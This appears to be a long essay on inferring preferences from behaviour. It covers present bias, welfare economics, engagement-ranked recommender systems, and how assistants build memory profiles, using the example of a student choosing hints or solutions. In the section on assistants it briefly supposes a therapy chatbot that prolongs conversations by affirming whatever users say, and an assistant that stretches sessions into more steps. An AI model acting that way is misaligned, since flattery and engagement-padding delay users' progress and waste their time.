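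Knowing when a person works isn't enough to tell whether she is present-biased, meaning that she gives today's effort too much weight. In *Identifying Present-Bias from the Timing of Choices*, Heidhues and Strack (2019) consider a person who has to finish a task by a deadline. The effort it takes varies randomly from day to day, and only she sees how much it takes. She may put the task off because of present bias or because she sensibly hopes for an easier day. Heidhues and Strack assume the observer knows the exact probability that she finishes on each day, as if from unlimited data. They prove that if these probabilities never fall as the deadline approaches, they are consistent with no present bias under some distribution of effort and benefits.

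Researchers can still make an estimate by assuming a particular distribution, but the result depends heavily on which one they assume. In one example, the person has no present bias, so the true β is 1. An analyst who assumes the wrong family of distributions, but the right mean and variance, estimates β at between 0.561 and 0.819. Some of the wrong models fit so closely that an analyst with ordinary data would struggle to notice the error.

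### Data that would separate the explanations

Choices are more informative when the meanings of the hypotheses lead to different predictions. Suppose the assistant asks the student on Sunday whether she wants hints or solutions on Wednesday, and holds her to the answer. If she has a 10 percent chance of picking hints under A and an 80 percent chance under B, a single choice of hints lowers the probability of A from 0.46 to about 0.10. These rates are guesses too, but a tempted student should plan differently from how she acts, so there is a reason to expect a large difference on Sunday. There was no comparable reason to expect 80 percent rather than 90 percent on an ordinary evening.

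Limits that a user sets for herself are also informative, though their absence is less so. In Heidhues and Strack's model, as long as the difficulty of a task varies in the same way every day, even a person who knows about her present bias never wants an earlier deadline, because it would leave her fewer chances of an easy day. Students who impose deadlines on themselves must therefore expect their circumstances to change, or else the standard formula for present bias doesn't describe them. An observer who looks for present bias only among people who set deadlines will miss some of it.

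The assistant could also look at what she chooses when she has no deadline, such as on a free afternoon, and can request hints as easily as solutions. If she still asks for solutions as often as she does late at night, pressure doesn't explain much of her behavior, although habit might.

Results would also help. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, study people who learn by trial which option works but misjudge the outcomes. Suppose a finished solution teaches the student something 30 percent of the time, and she mistakes half of the failures for successes. She will then see success 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 65 percent of the time. If she misjudges hints in the same way, she will behave exactly like a student who judges outcomes correctly and whose actual success rates equal the rates the first student perceives. No record of actions alone, however long, can distinguish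 these students, but an observer can distinguish them by also seeing results, such as exam marks.

Biechy and colleagues also tested a more aggressive method on simulated users, in which they made an option fail repeatedly. Unbiased users soon abandoned it, while users with strong confirmation bias, who discounted evidence against what they already believed, kept choosing it. About 16 forced failures in a row separated the two groups well. The researchers say that this method would drive real people away and that nobody should fabricate outcomes. A voluntary quiz without the assistant would be a more acceptable way to give the student evidence about what she has learned.

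### When economists discount a choice

Welfare economists face the same problem when they judge policies by people's preferences. *How are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) defines "normative preferences" as those that represent a person's actual interests, and lists five conditions under which choices are likely to depart from them. Most of its evidence comes from saving and investment.

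| Condition | Evidence from personal finance | The student's case |
|---|---|---|
| Passive choice | At four firms, 25 to 43 percent of new employees joined a retirement plan when they had to sign up, and 86 to 96 percent when they had to opt out | The assistant writes complete code unless she objects |
| Complexity | Each ten extra funds on a plan's menu went with 1.5 to 2 percentage points less participation | She would have to search through settings to get hints |
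| Limited experience | New credit card holders paid four times as much in fees as experienced ones | She is taking her first programming course |
| Marketing by others | Funds that track the same share index charge fees that differ about tenfold | Advertisements promise finished homework |
| Costs and benefits at different times | People plan to save more and then don't | She makes the effort tonight and benefits at the exam |

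All five conditions could apply to her. That is a reason to be cautious about her log, but it doesn't show what she would prefer if they didn't apply. Beshears and colleagues suggest six other sources of evidence: statistical models that include the biases, decisions without a default, the choices of experienced people, averages over many people, people's own reports, and the choices of people with relevant training.

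Requiring a decision without a default is the easiest of these to apply to an assistant. When one firm required new employees to say whether they wanted to join its retirement plan, about 95 percent answered. Enrollment was between the levels under opt-in and automatic enrollment, slightly closer to the latter. An assistant could similarly require the student to pick "hint" or "solution" before it answers.

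Experience is a less reliable guide for her. Credit card holders learn from fees, and paying one cuts their chance of paying another the next month by a third. A student gets no comparable warning when she skips an exercise. The chess students in Bastani's study did not learn to ask for less help, even after months of practice.

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, try to keep choice as the standard without asking what lies behind it. They say that a person unambiguously chooses x over y if she never picks y when x is available. The student has picked both hints and solutions, so she unambiguously chooses neither over the other, and the count of 34 to six makes no difference. Bernheim and Rangel consider letting common choices outweigh rare ones, but the count depends on how one divides up situations, and a rare situation may be the one in which a person decides best.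 The student's six requests for hints, for example, may have come on the only evenings when she wasn't exhausted.

To reach more definite conclusions, they discard choices that people made while misunderstanding their options because of failures of attention, memory, forecasting or learning. American visitors to Britain sometimes look left and step in front of a car coming from the right, but this doesn't mean they want to be hit. If the student didn't know during those 34 sessions that she could ask for a hint, her requests for solutions should not count as evidence that she preferred solutions to hints. Evidence of the misunderstanding has to come from something other than the choice itself, such as a simple test of what she knew.

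This works well for ignorance and less well for temptation. A tempted student may understand both options perfectly and still choose hints on Sunday but a solution on Wednesday. Some would trust Sunday's choice because she made it before she was tempted, while others would trust Wednesday's because only then could she feel how tired she was. Bernheim and Rangel write that "choice patterns alone cannot resolve that controversy." The student could choose in advance which of her choices should count, but she would be making that choice before she was tempted too. Bernheim and Rangel do show that in a standard model of saving, counting only decisions that settle a whole plan at once favors the earliest plan, but adopting that rule is also a judgment.

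### Whether there is a true preference to find

These proposals can give the impression that removing a person's errors would reveal a consistent preference beneath them. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) argue that economists are not entitled to assume this. They say that much of the field treats a human being as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, without explaining how such an agent would form its preferences.

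In one experiment, students who had just received a coffee mug wanted a median of $7.12 to give it up. Others who were choosing between a mug and cash valued the mug at $3.12. The wording of the offer more than doubled the price, which seems irrational, but the students' choices don't show which price is right.

Infante and colleagues test the idea of an inner agent by imagining Joe, a cafeteria customer who takes cake or fruit, whichever is more prominent on the counter. They give him a double, SuperReasoner, who has the same feelings but unlimited information, intelligence and self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much more he would enjoy the cake. If these facts don't settle which is better overall, he makes no error of reasoning by taking the more prominent one. His choices can then depend on the display just as Joe's do, and perfect reasoning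 won't show that Joe preferred one all along.

The argument still allows that people make many mistakes. Some households pay more for electricity than another supplier would charge for the identical product, and Infante and colleagues accept that it is reasonable to call this an error. The student makes a similar error if she thinks a ten-minute exercise will take an hour. But full information may not settle her choice between a free evening and becoming a better programmer.

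*The econ within or the econ above* replies that preferences can be purified without assuming an inner agent. The standard can be structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together rather than how she reasons. This answers the objection that purification relies on bad psychology, but coherence alone may not determine which attitude she should revise. A student who wants to learn and also wants every answer immediately could become coherent by dropping either wish.

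An endorsed preference, as used here, doesn't have to exist before a student reflects. She may form it when she looks at her exam mark and thinks about what she wants from the course. The criticism by Infante and colleagues therefore applies most strongly to an assistant that claims to have found her true preference in the log. It also raises the possibility that she has no settled preference, if her verdict changes with how someone presents the facts. Infante and colleagues allow that a doctor may need to build a consistent set of preferences from a patient's inconsistent answers to decide on a treatment. An assistant could do the same with a log, as long as nobody mistakes the result for a discovery about the person.

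### The case for trusting choices

Economists came to rely on choices because people give up money, time or alternatives to get what they choose, whereas they can say almost anything without sacrificing much. When the student asks for a hint at 11 p.m., she gives up sleep, which is better evidence that she wants to learn than her saying so to her assistant. Beshears and colleagues want economists to take self-reports seriously, but they agree that nobody should accept them at face value.

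People also choose using knowledge that no observer has. The student knows which exercises repeat last week's, whether she has another exam tomorrow and how much she cares about programming. Economists make the same point when they derive the choice formula from reasons hidden from the observer. Choices that look inconsistent in the log may be sensible responses to circumstances it doesn't contain. The method still works very well for some purposes. Rawat and Rust describe how researchers used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travelers weigh factors like distance, traffic and scenery, and improved the quality of Google Maps' recommended routes by 16 to 24 percent.

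An official or company that claims to know what people really want can use the claim to justify almost anything. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that an observer who is free to decide how irrational a person is can attribute any desire to her, and no behavior will contradict him. The observer may also be biased or profit from the answer. Beshears and colleagues say they would pick consumer autonomy over government paternalism "without hesitation", and that government should withdraw when measures of people's interests conflict.

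People can often manage their own weaknesses, as dieters do when they avoid the sweets aisle. *Be Happy* describes the objection that outside correction deprives people of the chance to learn how to do this. Infante and colleagues add that citizens who know their choices depend on context may still want others to respect those choices. On this view, the student is entitled to an answer without first proving that her requests express a consistent preference.

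This is a strong case against overriding people because of a general theory of human error. Someone who wants to refuse the student's request should have specific evidence that it was a mistake, and even then may have no right to refuse. Warning her about her exam would leave the decision with her.

The case is weaker when used to defend everything a system might infer from her log. Many logged acts take almost no effort, such as giving a thumbs-up or letting the next video play. When present bias is at work, much of the harm comes after the choice, so she may eventually experience it without having given it full weight when she chose. She knows more about her own evening than about how much she will remember in a month. An observer who trusts her choices also risks attributing desires to her, because reading 34 requests as 34 endorsements assumes a particular way of choosing.

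Respecting a user's choices doesn't require the assistant to anticipate them. If she asks for a solution and gets one, the assistant has respected her choice. If it starts to supply solutions before she asks, it is acting on a prediction, and sometimes she would have asked for a hint instead.

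## What recommender systems show about engagement and value

Recommender systems use predictions from usage logs to choose which posts, videos or articles to show a person next. Most large platforms rank items mainly by predicted engagement, such as clicks, replies and viewing time. They have done this long enough for researchers to compare what people engage with to what they say they want, and to study what happens when the ranking changes.

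### When longer sessions are worse

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) opens with a party guest who has absent-mindedly eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host might refill the bowl because the guest seems to love chips, but the guest might be hoping the host will take it away. The paper's model assumes that a platform, like the host, wants its users to be happy but can observe only how much they consume, so any harm comes from misreading their behavior.

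In the model, two decision-makers share control of each user. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the current item. System 2 looks ahead and decides whether to open the platform and, when system 1 doesn't decide, whether to continue. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that system 2's preferences are the user's actual preferences, which settles by definition the dispute over whether to trust the student's Sunday plan or her Wednesday choice.

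Suppose the student takes a break from programming to watch short videos. Each video is worth v̄ to system 2 on average while its interest lasts. The time has an opportunity cost W, the value of what she could have done instead. After each video, system 2's interest continues with probability q, which the researchers call the content's "span". Once that interest ends, later videos are worth nothing to system 2. The researchers call p the content's "moreishness". It is the probability that a video appeals to system 1, in which case she automatically moves on to the next one.

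Her session has two parts. In the first, system 2 is still interested and gains v̄ − W per video. This part lasts for 1/(1 − q) videos on average, for the same reason that it takes six rolls of a die on average to get a six. In the second part, system 2 is done and loses W per video, but she can't leave until a video fails to appeal to system 1. This part lasts for p/(1 − p) videos on average, and it may last for none. Adding the parts gives the expected session length T and the expected utility S:

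T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

S = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If S would be negative, system 2 never opens the platform, and both quantities are zero. With v̄ = 1.5, W = 1 and q = 0.8, making the videos more moreish has these effects:

| Moreishness p | Videos per session | Utility per session |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 1.5 |
| 0.7 | 7.3 | 0.2 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 0 |

As p rises to 0.7, her sessions get almost 50% longer but lose nearly all their value. At 0.75, an average session would leave her worse off than not watching, so she stops visiting. The platform would see her engagement climb until she suddenly quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness changes, the content that maximizes session length leaves the user with a utility of exactly zero. In this example, that happens when p is about 0.71 and she watches 7.5 videos per session.

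More engagement can also be a sign of improvement. If the platform kept p at 0 and found videos that held her interest for longer, raising q from 0.8 to 5/6, she would again watch six videos per session, but her utility would rise to 3. The platform can't distinguish this change from an increase in p to 0.5 by session length alone, although the first is worth twice as much to her.

Content usually changes in several ways at once. Suppose videos become more enjoyable as they become more moreish, so that v̄ = 1.5 + 0.8p. As p rises from 0 to 0.5, her sessions lengthen from five videos to six and her utility rises from 2.5 to 3.5. If p then rises to 0.8, she watches nine videos, but her utility falls to 1.7. A platform that saw engagement and satisfaction rise together at first would be wrong to expect this to continue.

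Kleinberg and colleagues use the term "content manifold" for the combinations of moreishness, span and value that the available content allows. They prove that if the most engaging content is worse for the user than the best content available, it must either be more moreish or have a longer span and a lower value. An example of the second case is a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. Engagement is a good guide when none of the content is very moreish and all of it has about the same value.

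A platform can look for signs of moreishness. It can survey people after sessions of different lengths to see whether satisfaction falls beyond some point. It can suggest a break and count how many people leave immediately, since someone who still wants to watch will probably continue. It can also check whether a change that lengthens sessions makes fewer people visit. But minimizing the time that users regret would be a poor goal, because a platform would meet it perfectly if nobody visited.

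The model favors platforms by assuming that users correctly predict what a visit will be worth to them, so that on average nobody is worse off for visiting. Somebody who overestimates her self-control, or who stays because her friends do, could be worse off after every visit and still return. The model also leaves out habit, which the experiments on phone use found to be important.

### What it costs to steer an algorithm

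A user who knows that her impulses mislead a recommender could try to correct it. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, calculates what this would require of her. In one of his examples, a person wants calm music while working but is also a fan of a singer whose songs distract her. Whenever she plays one of these songs, she keeps listening for a long time, so a service that maximizes listening time has a reason to keep offering the singer.

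In Shirali's model, a listener's system 2 decides whether to accept a recommendation, and her system 1 decides how long she then listens. The service infers what kind of user she is from what she accepts. To steer it toward calm music, she has to refuse the singer so often that recommending calm music brings the service more listening time on average. Each time she refuses, she misses a song she would have enjoyed, though less than calm music.

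Let a calm piece be worth r(b) to her and one of the singer's songs be worth r(a). The more listeners there are who really do want the singer, the harder it is for her to stand out. If there are enough of them, refusing is worthwhile for her only if

1/(1 − γ) > r(b)/(r(b) − r(a))

Here γ is how much she values a reward at the next recommendation relative to the same reward now. The left side is her effective horizon, roughly how many recommendations ahead she takes into account. If r(b) is 10 and r(a) is 8, she has to look more than five recommendations ahead. If r(a) is 9, she has to look more than ten ahead, because she gains less from steering and gives up more with each refusal. A less patient user accepts every song, and the service keeps offering them.

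A button for showing disinterest would help, even if pressing it took some effort. She could then tell the service what she wanted and still play the occasional song. Suppose pressing the button lowers her utility by 1, and she listens to the singer for twice as long as to calm music. If r(b) is 10 and r(a) is 8, the horizon she needs falls from 5 to 3.5.

These results are theoretical and assume that a listener knows what each kind of music is worth to her and that the service already knows how each kind of user behaves. Real users seldom make the effort to steer their recommendations. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports that most platforms find that no more than a few percent of people use any ranking control apart from following accounts. Defaults have a much larger effect. An internal Meta document found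 that 0.72 percent of people chose to hide like counts when they had to turn the setting on, but 35 percent left them hidden when that was the default.

### What people say about what the ranking picks

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) tested whether engagement-based ranking gives people what they say they want. The researchers preregistered their hypotheses and analysis, and recruited 806 American users of Twitter (now X) in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking had selected for each person, and covered the page so that the person couldn't see them yet. At the same time, the researchers collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed.

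Participants then rated all these tweets in random order. For each tweet, they judged which emotions the author expressed, reported which emotions they felt themselves, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter. If a tweet was political, they also judged its leaning and whether it expressed hostility toward the other side, and reported how it made them feel about each side.

The chronological list reflects whom people chose to follow, so the comparison isolates what the ranking added. Milli and colleagues measured the differences in standard deviations (SD), a unit based on how much tweets ordinarily vary. The tweets that Twitter selected expressed more anger (0.47 SD) and were more partisan and more hostile to political opponents (0.24 SD each). Among political tweets, the difference in expressed anger was 0.75 SD. Reading the selected tweets made people angrier (0.27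 SD) but also slightly happier (0.12 SD). The researchers also had the language model GPT-4 label the tweets, with similar results.

Overall, participants wanted to see the tweets selected by the engagement-based ranking slightly more than the chronological ones, by 0.06 SD, but they wanted to see the selected political tweets less, by 0.18 SD. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform with the engagement-based ranking. The audit therefore gives little reason to think that such ranking fails people in general. It gives more reason to distrust engagement as a signal of which political tweets people want to see, since they are drawn to tweets they say they would rather not see.

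The researchers also simulated a feed of the ten tweets each person most wanted to see, out of the roughly twenty they had rated. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the one Twitter selected, but mostly because it included fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents. It also contained less hostility toward the reader's own side, but about as much toward the other side. Ranking by stated preference may therefore reinforce views that people already hold.

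The pool of tweets was small, and engagement had determined about half of it. Participants might have welcomed civil tweets from opponents if there had been more of them. When the researchers broke ties in favor of less hostile tweets, the simulated feed became much less hostile without showing people more from their own side. People may also endorse a one-sided feed after thinking about it, but that would not show that the feed is good for a democracy.

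The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users generally, and they rated each tweet once, in a survey. Participants could answer yes or no to "tweets like this" in seconds, so their answers are stated preferences and may not be endorsed ones. The answers still show a conflict between two kinds of evidence about the same tweets.

### Recommending what people ideally want

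Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, tried to close this gap by changing what a recommender optimizes for. They first showed 898 people 52 social media posts about news articles. For each article, people rated from 0 to 100 how much they "actually" wanted to read it and how much they would "ideally" want to. They also rated how likely they were to read it now and to save it for later. The researchers then trained models to predict both kinds of preference for ten of the articles from people's read-now and save-for-later ratings of the other 42.

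In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants rated the 42 posts. Each then received one of the remaining ten articles, which was either the one the models predicted they actually most wanted to read, the one the models predicted they would ideally most want to read, or a random one. Both kinds of personalized recommendation did better than random ones on every measure. The main comparison covered the 2,504 people for whom the actual and ideal recommendations would have differed. For instance, the ideal model was more likely to pick personal finance tips, while the actual model was more likely to pick an article about a paternity scandal.

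| Measure | Actual preference | Ideal preference |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it (1–7) | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off after reading it (1–7) | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent (1–7) | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would pay for the service, per month | $1.84 | $2.19 |
| Would use the service again (1–7) | 3.30 | 3.48 |

Targeting ideal preferences therefore lowered the click rate by 12 percentage points and enjoyment by half a point, but people felt better off and said they would pay about a fifth more. Everybody read the recommended article whether or not they had chosen it, so the later ratings don't come only from people who were keen to read it. The gain in feeling better off was similar for those who had chosen the article and those who hadn't.

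The conflict between actual and ideal preferences was also less common than the headline result may suggest. Khambatta and colleagues chose the ten articles because the two ratings differed widely on them, but about half of the people in the first study would still have been recommended the same article either way. For the rest, switching to the ideal recommendation lowered how much they actually wanted to read the article by about 4 points out of 100 and raised how much they ideally wanted to read it by about 15. Many people could apparently have received articles closer to their ideals while giving up little of what they wanted at the time.

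The main weakness is that everything happened in one session. Participants said right after reading that they felt better off, which shows immediate approval, but nobody checked a month later whether they had used the finance tips. Someone who believes she ought to read about saving may also believe she ought to say it helped. Participants did not have to pay the amounts they named, and in a pilot study almost half named zero. It is also unknown whether people would return to the service week after week, which would matter a lot to a company that had just lost 12 points in clicks.

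### What platforms learned by asking

Platforms have evidence from longer periods, though they publish little of it. Cunningham and colleagues used a workshop with 18 participants, most from seven large platforms, to collect what is known. They found strong evidence that ranking by predicted engagement keeps people coming back. When Facebook and Instagram gave some users a mostly chronological feed in 2020, the time those users spent fell by 20 percent on Facebook and 10 percent on Instagram over three months.

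They also found that platforms can often keep more users by ranking on more than predicted engagement. YouTube once lowered the ranking of videos it considered trashy or sensational. Three weeks later, people were watching 0.5 percent less, but by three months viewing had recovered and exceeded that of a comparison group. Facebook tested the reverse by removing some of the quality terms from the ranking for a random group of users. Those users were more active after a month but less active after two years.

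Companies usually test a change for one or two weeks before deciding whether to launch it, which is too short to see such reversals. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), based on another industry workshop, reports that when a social media platform changes its ranking, the effect on daily visitors takes about a month to reach half its eventual size.

Retention, or whether people keep coming back, is better evidence of value than clicks are. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, the reflective system 2 decides whether to visit, so a fall in visits shows that something is wrong. But people also return out of habit or because everyone they know is there, so a platform that maximized retention could still keep users who wished it didn't exist.

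Platforms can also use item-level surveys, which ask a small random sample of users questions such as "Is this post worth your time?" Five of the seven platforms at the workshop used such surveys and trained models to predict the answers for everyone else. These predictions are weak. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 with people's real answers, so its model accounted for about 4 percent of the variation. They can still be useful when a platform averages them over millions of posts. In a 15-day test, Facebook added predicted "worth your time" answers to its ranking of political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12 percent. Several platforms said that at least one of their survey models was correlated with long-term retention, but Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence for this.

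Survey answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. People often answer differently when a platform asks whether a post angers them than when it asks whether the post would anger others. Many give a 4 or 5 on any five-point scale, so YouTube has used options that run from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding". Platforms also try out wordings until the answers match quality measures they already have. According to former employees, Facebook chose to ask whether a post was "good for the world" because the answers correlated with other measures of misinformation. A survey selected in this way reflects the company's existing policy more than what users endorse.

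Ranking changes usually shift broad measures such as well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. A 2018 Facebook survey of 100,000 people found no difference in well-being after a major change intended to promote "meaningful social interaction". This could mean that ranking matters little for people's lives, or that these measures are not sensitive enough to detect an effect. A small average effect may also hide a large effect on a few people, such as someone with an eating disorder whose feed is full of diet videos.

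### What else algorithms absorb from behavior

In *Human bias in algorithm design*, Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues argue that temptation is only one way behavior misleads an algorithm. People also decide quickly, from habit and association, and these decisions can reflect prejudices they don't know they have. For example, Amazon trained a hiring algorithm on its past decisions, and the algorithm revealed a bias against women that had gone unnoticed in the individual decisions.

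Algorithms also tend to miss the circumstances in which people chose. Employees save more for retirement when the money comes out of future raises than out of present pay. An algorithm would infer that they like saving or that they don't, depending on which situation its training data came from, and either inference would reveal little about the employees themselves. Recommenders also favor popular items because they have more data about them, and people then choose from what they are shown.

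Morewedge and colleagues suggest comparing behavior with self-reports to find out where they diverge. They don't recommend replacing behavior with self-reports, because people know that they prefer the nachos to the salad but often can't tell why, so their explanations may be wrong. They also suggest learning from situations in which people choose more carefully. One audit of Facebook found less bias against out-groups in an algorithm trained on whom people befriended than in one trained on what they consumed in the news feed.

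In the Twitter audit, asking people what they wanted to see reduced their exposure to political opponents, which complicates that advice. Milli and colleagues suggest that favoring one's own political side may be partly a deliberate preference, unlike favoring one's own race or religion. If so, more careful choices would remove some biases but preserve others.

### Field experiments in 2025 and 2026

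Recent experiments on real platforms confirm that ranking affects how much people use them. The experiments provide weaker evidence that reducing engagement makes people better off.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, paid 4,965 active American users of X to stay on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Switching from the chronological to the algorithmic feed raised engagement by 0.14 SD. The opposite switch lowered it by 0.06 SD, which could have been chance. Neither switch had a detectable effect on well-being. People who switched to the algorithmic feed also followed new accounts and kept following them after leaving it. Earlier recommendations can therefore shape a chronological feed, so the Twitter audit's baseline may not purely reflect what people chose for themselves.

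*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) compared five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X over six months around the 2024 US presidential election. The researchers randomly assigned 9,386 people to one of these rankings or to the platforms' own, and a browser extension rearranged each person's desktop feed. Two of the five promoted posts with qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and one of those two also demoted toxic posts. The other three added news from reliable sources, posts that contradicted political stereotypes, or posts likely to interest both Democrats and Republicans.

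The new rankings slightly reduced hostility between supporters of the two parties, by 0.027 SD on average. The gap between how warmly people felt toward their own party and the other one shrank by about 1.5 points out of 100. An earlier ten-day experiment on X, covered in The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, rearranged the feeds of 1,256 Americans and also reduced the gap slightly, by 2.1 points.

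Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 minutes on X, so changing a ranking's goal doesn't always reduce use. Unexpectedly, people reported slightly worse experiences, by 0.038 SD, and no improvement in well-being. The worse experiences came mainly from the rankings that added news and challenged stereotypes. Stray and colleagues suggest that these may have displaced posts that people found valuable. The experiment shows that feeds designed for society's benefit may make users' experience worse. It is a weaker test of feeds designed around endorsed preferences, because the researchers chose the goals without asking each user what she would endorse.

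*Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) describes a short-video recommender trained partly on occasional satisfaction questionnaires. In a seven-day test on about 5 percent of the platform's traffic, the new version increased both reported satisfaction and watch time. But the test was short, and the platform measured satisfaction with the same kind of questionnaire used to train the system.

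*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) shows how sensitive use can be to a small change in content. A campaign on another video platform changed at most one in 400 of the videos that each user received. Total use rose by about 2 percent during the campaign week, and use at night rose by nearly 15 percent. The figures don't show whether viewers regretted watching late at night, though such viewing may reflect a lapse of self-control.

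There is also evidence that learning from behavior benefits people. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (Uğurel and Yabe, 2026) cites a large field experiment in which personalized rankings benefited consumers substantially more than a list of bestsellers did, although some gained much more than others. Critics of engagement-based ranking have to say what would replace it, and a feed that ignores behavior altogether will often be worse.

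### What carries over to assistants

Session length is probably an ambiguous sign of value for assistants too. Shirali points out that a student may benefit from a long conversation with a chatbot, while an engineer who needs a quick answer benefits from a short one. A therapy chatbot could keep people talking by affirming whatever they say, even if this delayed their progress. An assistant could also lengthen a session in the second way Kleinberg and colleagues identify, by taking more steps and providing less value in each. If the assistant gave the student her program one function at a time and asked whether she wanted the next, she would send more messages and learn nothing extra.

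Search engines that use generative AI already face a version of this problem, because people may read the answer and leave satisfied without clicking anything. *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* (2026) describes a ranking change that improved click-based measures but lowered the predicted number of these satisfied departures. Another change had the opposite effects. A team could therefore approve or reject the same change depending on which measure it trusted. The number of satisfied departures is a model's estimate, so it doesn't prove that people were satisfied.

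Platforms' experience also suggests giving more weight to actions that take effort. The workshop participants found that long comments and bookmarks were usually better signs of long-term retention than quick reactions. When YouTube began counting watch time as well as clicks in 2012, it lost clicks but gained returning viewers. For the student's assistant, a carefully rewritten request may similarly be more informative than a thumbs-up, but this needs to be checked.

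Steering an assistant ought to be easier than steering a feed. The student can type "give me hints this week", which takes little effort and is an unusually clear signal. Workshop participants thought that generative AI might allow this kind of control over feeds, but doubted that people who rarely press a button would write whole sentences. People who use assistants already write sentences. If her assistant learned mainly from which outputs she accepted, however, she would be in the same position as Shirali's music listener. She would have to turn down finished solutions on nights when she needed them, just to influence what it offered later.

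Other findings may not carry over to assistants. The next video can start by itself, but an assistant normally waits for a request, which gives system 2 more chances to stop. The model of sessions also doesn't represent the student's main problem, which is impulsively asking for the wrong thing rather than being unable to end a session. The Twitter results on anger and partisanship come from choosing among posts that other people wrote to attract attention, and a private conversation about a sorting program has no obvious counterpart to those posts. None of the numbers, such as the 12-point loss in clicks, should be expected to apply.

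The largest difference between recommender systems and assistants is that users ask assistants for particular things. An assistant that answers a request for a finished program with a hint has refused the request, whereas a news service that recommends finance tips to someone who would rather have read about a scandal has refused nothing, because she asked for neither. The experiment by Khambatta and colleagues is therefore better evidence for offering the student a hint alongside the solution than for withholding the solution.

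Recommender research has more bearing on what an assistant does without being asked. Uğurel and Yabe propose that a recommender should make a suggestion only if it is likely enough to leave the user better off, after accounting for the burden of following it. They tested this rule only on simulated travelers, but it would suit an assistant deciding whether to write the student's next program before she asks for it.

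## How an assistant turns a log into a profile

An assistant can write the student's next program before she asks only if the system predicts that she will want it. Developers can derive this prediction from her log by having the assistant keep notes about her or by fitting a statistical model to her choices. They can also train one shared model on the reactions of all their users, which involves no profile of her but still changes the answers she gets. Each method includes a step that treats what she did as evidence of what she prefers. Software usually makes this inference automatically, so nobody checks whether it is sound.

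### From a conversation to a note

A language model has no record of earlier conversations unless somebody supplies one. It works from its context, the text it receives with each request. Developers create long-term memory without changing the model itself. *It's (Getting) Personal* (Sampson and Bogen, 2025) explains that they store details or summaries of past conversations outside the model and add some of them to the context later.

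*Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk et al., 2026) describes a simple system built at Meta. A language model decides whether a user's message contains personal information worth keeping and, if so, condenses that information into a short note. The system then looks for the most similar existing note. If the two are similar enough, the language model replaces the old note with a merged one. Otherwise, the system adds the new note. When the user next makes a request, the system retrieves the few notes closest to it in meaning and puts the relevant details in the context.

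The student's evenings might pass through such a system like this:

| Stage | What the system holds | What has gone missing |
|---|---|---|
| Log | Tuesday, 11:05 p.m.: "sorting program, just the code, it's due at midnight" | What she would have asked for with more time |
| Summary | User asked for a complete sorting program without an explanation | The date, the hour and the deadline |
| Note, after more such evenings | User prefers complete solutions | The six requests for hints and her aim of learning |
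| Context of a later request | The same note, placed before a question about loops | The age of the note and the evidence for it |

The model turns her requests into a preference when it writes that she "prefers" complete solutions. A separate note might still record that she wants to learn, but the system would have to retrieve that note, and a request for a sorting program probably resembles the note about complete solutions more closely.

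A system can keep more of a preference's context if its notes have a place for it. Hao, Mehri and colleagues (2026), in *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents*, store each preference as a condition and an action, such as "solving algebra" and "show each step". A small language model extracts these pairs from recent messages. In a test, it found 97.5 percent of the preferences it should have found, but only 37.7 percent of those it extracted were correct. Hao and colleagues accepted the errors because later steps filter out irrelevant notes. But if a condition contains a word such as "always" or "general", the preference skips retrieval and goes straight into the model's context. The effect of the student's note would therefore depend heavily on whether its condition was "homework due tonight" or "any task".

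The system also uses her next message to learn which notes to retrieve. Words like "thanks" and "continue" count in favor of the notes it has just used, and "redo" and "incorrect" count against them. In tests with simulated users, it completed about as many math and programming tasks as a strong alternative, with less effort from the users. This is a benefit, since someone who always wants code in Python shouldn't have to say so every time. But "thanks" expresses immediate approval, and it affects which preferences the assistant acts on later.

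### What ChatGPT stored about its users

Dash, Das and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, examined data donated by 80 regular ChatGPT users, who had requested it under European privacy law. ChatGPT had saved 2,050 memories about 65 of them. Only 4 percent of these memories followed a message in which the user asked it to remember, save or forget something, and ChatGPT initiated the other 96 percent itself. The researchers identified these requests by searching for particular words, so they may have missed some, but probably not enough to change the overall result.

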